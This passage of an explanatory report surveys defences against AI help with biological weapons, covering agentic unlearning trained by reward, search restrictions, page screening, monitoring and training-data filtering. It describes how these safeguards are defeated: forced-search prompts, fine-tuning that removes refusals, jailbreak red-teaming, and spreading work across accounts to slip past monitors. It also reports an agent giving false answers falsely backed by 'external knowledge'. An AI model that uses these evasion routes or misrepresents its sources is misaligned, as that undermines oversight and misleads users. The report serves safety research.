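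1. The software places the unlearned model in a simulated agent environment with search tools and gives it a question. Some questions concern the forgotten material and others concern knowledge the model should keep. A further 80 are harmless tool tasks, such as checking a calendar.
2. The model makes four attempts at the question. Each attempt is a complete run, with its tool calls, their results and a final answer.
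3. Another language model, the judge, reads each run and gives it a reward.
4. Training makes the better runs more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The rewards depend on which kind of question it was.

| Reward | Question about forgotten material | Question about retained material |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Refuses, or says nothing informative | Correct and helpful |
| +0.5 | | Partly correct |
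| +0.3 | Ambiguous, with no clear leak | |
| 0 | | Unclear |
| −0.5 | Looks for the answer without exposing it | Wrong, unsupported, or irrelevant tool use |
| −1.0 | The information appears somewhere in the run | Needless refusal or serious invention |
| −2.0 | The final answer reveals it | |

A reward for the final answer alone couldn't discourage a search that happened to find nothing. Scoring the whole run can.

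The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each run with the other attempts at the same question. If the rewards are *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>4</sub>, the advantage of run *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_4)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_4)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model has unlearned the year the WHO was founded. In one attempt it says that it doesn't know (+1), in another it searches and finds nothing (−0.5), in another it opens a page with the date but doesn't repeat it (−1), and in the last it answers "1948" (−2). The mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1. Training mainly encourages the refusal and discourages the correct answer. The fruitless search gets a slight push upwards, because it did better than average.

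If all four runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This could easily happen with an agent that always searches and always answers. Where possible, Chen and colleagues therefore made at least two runs in each group end in a safe reply such as "I do not know" and at least two use no tools, so some of the training consists of practising stock refusals.

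The full loss also limits how fast and how far the model changes:

$$L = -\,\text{average of } \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{first stage}})$$

Here ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model now gives to run *i*, divided by the probability it gave when it produced the run. The clip stops a single batch from having too much influence. With ε at 0.2, for example, a good run that has become 1.5 times as likely counts as only 1.2 times as likely, so making it even more likely brings no further gain. The KL term measures how far the model's output has drifted from that of the first-stage model, and β sets the penalty for this drift. The penalty is meant to preserve both the model's general ability and the forgetting from the first stage.

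### How much the second stage achieved

The table shows forget-set scores for models that went through NPO first. Tools raised these scores, and the last column gives the share of that increase that the second stage removed.

| Test and model | NPO, no tools | NPO, with tools | Second stage, with tools | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 88% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 | 76% |
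| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 | 90% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 | 70% |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 | 46% |

These are large reductions, though tools still add something in every row. The finished agent's score of 47.5 is still about four-fifths of the 57.7 that the base Qwen-3-4B scored without tools. Nearly all of it came from the weights, since the same agent scored 45.1 with its tools switched off. The second stage removed most of the gain from tools but did not fix the weaknesses of NPO.

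The agent still used a tool on 63.6% of the questions about forgotten people, down from 76.6%, so the training must have worked largely by changing what the agent searched for or what it did with the results. When asked where "King" was born, the agent searched and then asked which King the user meant. In another example, it attributed an H. P. Lovecraft collection to Ramsey Campbell and claimed that "external knowledge" confirmed this. Incorrect answers and refusals both avoid the largest penalty. A confident false answer given after a search hardly matters for celebrity trivia, but it could badly mislead a biologist.

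The models kept their other knowledge and skills fairly well. Scores on questions about related people fell from 60.6 to 55.8 for Qwen-3-4B and from 77.2 to 71.1 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but rose from 80.7 to 85.7 for Qwen-3-8B. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, the agent got 35 right, compared with 37 before the second stage. The protection also carried over, without further training, when the team replaced several search tools with similar ones. The RWKU score was 46.7, compared with 64.0 for the NPO agent with the same replacements.

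It is less clear how well the training generalises to new questions. Chen and colleagues trained on 28 questions about Stephen King and tested on 19 others, and the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8, a difference of about three questions.

The result also depends on the judge. Separate models trained with two other judges scored 53.1 and 60.0 on RWKU instead of 47.5. The best judge gave exactly the same reward as human annotators on only 64% of 72 runs. Plain training on fixed refusals took a little over half as long and brought the score down to 59.9, about the same as the full method with the least suitable judge.

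### Users who force a search or retrain the model

A deployer who wants the forgotten material will push the agent to find it. Chen and colleagues added instructions that forced a search on every question, and the most effective one raised the second-stage agent's score from 47.5 to 59.6. That is far below the 89.9 that the NPO agent reached under the same instruction, but slightly above the base model's score with no tools.

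Lin and colleagues propose a standard under which the 59.6 is the figure that counts. If *c* is the set-up (the model alone, with memory, or with tools) and *s* is a permitted way of prompting it, an agent has unlearned the material when

$$\max_{c,\,s}\ \text{recovery}(c, s) \le \epsilon_f \quad \text{and} \quad \text{loss of useful ability} \le \epsilon_r$$

The developer chooses the two thresholds. Using the maximum across prompts makes the test demanding, which is sensible for assessing misuse because a determined person will keep whichever prompt works. The usual weakness is that testers can only try the prompts they have thought of.

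Chen and colleagues assume that the deployer controls the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model. That is a large omission for open-weight models, which users can retrain. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that modest further training cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. The second stage of Chen and colleagues' method mostly teaches refusals and evasions, so further training would probably undo it too, though nobody seems to have checked.

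Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully close the gap, especially when a tool returns the answer in plain words. They also acknowledge that real agents may use tools, memory systems or groups of models unlike those in training. They suggest combining the method with access controls and monitoring.

They did not test biology either. A developer could write the same rewards for biology, but separating forgotten questions from retained ones would be much harder than separating Stephen King from other novelists. The judge would have to detect a hazardous fact in a long agent run full of legitimate virology. If it penalised too many ordinary searches, the agent would learn to avoid the subject, and vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool.

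### Restricting what an agent can search

A provider that runs the search itself can exclude some sources from it. This stops an agent from reading a paper that is available nowhere else, but it does little to hide facts that many pages repeat. Suppose each page that states a fact has an independent 90% chance of being blocked. The agent then has a 90% chance of being unable to find a fact that appears on one page, but only a 12% chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) if the fact appears on 20 pages. Specialist laboratory results should therefore be easier to keep from an agent than widely repeated facts, such as a novelist's birthplace.

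An agent's memory can also defeat the restriction. Lin and colleagues point out that a fact may pass from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile, so deleting the original record isn't enough. A provider that blocks a source would also have to clear any notes its agents had already made from it.

Legitimate researchers lose access to the same papers, unless the provider opens a restricted database to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. That requires vetting, which is slow and tends to favour people at well-known institutions. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also lists trusted access among the company's measures for the life sciences. Direct evidence is thin, as no published test appears to compare a biology agent's scores with and without restricted sources.

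### Screening the pages that come back

A provider can use a classifier to screen each page before it reaches the model and withhold the hazardous ones, instead of blocking whole sites. This could keep out a dangerous passage on an otherwise respectable site, but it can't prevent a user from collecting harmless-looking pieces separately.

The closest evidence comes from classifiers that developers built to filter training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They scored each one by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. A large model working from written rules scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94.

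Those figures probably overstate the classifiers' performance, because Claude wrote the test documents. When the team used the top-scoring classifier as a second check on the smaller one and trained a model on the filtered data, the model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The same problem would arise with web pages that an agent finds.

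Even an accurate screen can block mostly harmless pages. Suppose it catches 95% of hazardous pages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, and that one in every 100 pages a biologist opens is hazardous. It would block about six of the 100, and about five of those would be harmless. These false alarms would fall mostly on people who work close to the hazardous topics, such as virologists. But a provider can switch the screen off for a vetted virologist more easily than it can undo circuit breaking, which builds the disruption into the weights.

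### Monitoring questions, searches and answers

Monitoring covers answers from both the weights and tools, since a monitor can inspect the whole exchange. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using automated detection and human reviewers, suspending accounts and, in egregious cases, reporting users to the police. The company also pays for "end-to-end" tests, in which experts try to get past all of its defences at once.

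A monitor doesn't have to catch every question. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI's research suggests that building a biological weapon with a model's help would take weeks or months of repeated questions. If a monitor has a chance *d* of flagging each session, its chance of flagging at least one of *n* sessions is

$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

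With *d* at only 5%, 39 sessions (the number in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial) would give an 86% chance of at least one flag. But the formula assumes that the chance of a flag in each session is independent of the others. Someone whose wording gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, and a careful person can spread the work over several accounts or companies.

The public evidence on monitoring is mostly about resistance to jailbreaks. Red teamers, people hired to attack a system to test it, spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early Anthropic model guarded by input and output classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions. This is fairly strong evidence that the classifiers resist jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a patient user who asks only reasonable-sounding questions. However, Zhang and colleagues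 found that nearly 90% of their novices had no apparent trouble with the safeguards on commercial models.

For newer systems, the most detailed figures concern hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later analysis to detect abuse. Some of the classifiers read the model's activations instead of its text. Notebookcheck reports that Astra refused 91.5% of known jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because developers can train against known attacks, the refusal rate may be lower for new ones.

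Monitoring reduces researchers' privacy somewhat and can interrupt their work. Notebookcheck also reports that when a safeguard flags one of Astra's actions, the software prompts the user to review it, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI conceded that this would cause more friction at launch than it wanted. Stopping an agent by mistake halfway through a long literature review would waste a lot of work.

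### What developers report about their own models

Developers have published more about these outer protections than about filtering biology from training data. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. It doesn't say how much the filters removed or how far they lowered the models' scores.

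Wallace and colleagues found that halving some of the biology data had little effect. They compared gpt-oss with another OpenAI model, o4-mini, rather than with an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss, so their finding doesn't show that the CBRN filters were useless.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative, since Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the filter. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if guessing counts as zero:

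$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 46% reduction on the full WMDP-Bio set. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot of biology. The chosen setting caused no significant loss on general benchmarks, although stricter settings mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. The team did not determine how much knowledge a filtered model would regain through further training or text in the prompt.

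We can't tell from that experiment what goes into Anthropic's products. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", which is too vague to show what was removed. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and helped write *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this kind of vagueness in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). She said companies could certainly filter their data, but "who knows if they do it", and blamed competition and worries about copyright. She has a stake in the subject, but the published record mostly supports her.

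Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Li and colleagues had instead proposed, in 2024, giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the base model. Anthropic's arrangement is easier to adjust because the company can change a safeguard without retraining the model. However, it leaves all of the model's knowledge in the weights, so it depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights.

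None of these documents reports a four-cell test with search, so outsiders can't tell how much of any biology filter's effect would remain once the model had a browser.

### When several layers fail at once

The usual argument for combining defences is that each covers a gap in another. A model trained on filtered data can still read and use a hazardous abstract, but circuit breaking makes this harder. In a closed service, removing knowledge from the weights also makes monitoring more useful, because the user then has to get the answer through a search that the provider can see.

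If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But failures often have a common cause. Suppose 5% of attempts are of a kind that defeats every layer, and that on the rest each layer fails independently with probability *p*. Then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,p^3$$

When *p* is 5.3%, each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, so testing it alone gives the same result as before. But about 5% of attempts get past all three layers, 50 times the 0.1% found by multiplying their miss rates.

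Several layers of defence can fail for the same reason. An expert who asks in the ordinary language of the field may get past the model's refusal training, the page screen and the monitor because the request looks legitimate. A company may also base several layers on the same definition of harm. Anthropic's experimental data filter belongs to the same family of rule-based classifiers as those the company built to screen conversations, so a topic missing from the rules could get through both.

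Releasing the weights is the most complete way to make several defences fail at once, because it removes the provider's monitoring and search restrictions and exposes the remaining defences to retraining. O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that further training combined with supplied documents beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The training undoes the circuit breaking, and the documents replace the information that the filter removed.

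Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone modified it. They removed its refusals, trained it further on biology and improved its use of a browser. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero, mainly because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, it also scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for "High" biological capability.

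The protections in gpt-oss had thus failed together. Wallace and colleagues judged the altered model at most marginally better at biology than the best open-weight models already available, though they hadn't given those models the same extra training. They accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. The damage was limited mostly by the model's modest overall ability in 2025, and a developer releasing a much stronger open-weight model can't count on the same limit.
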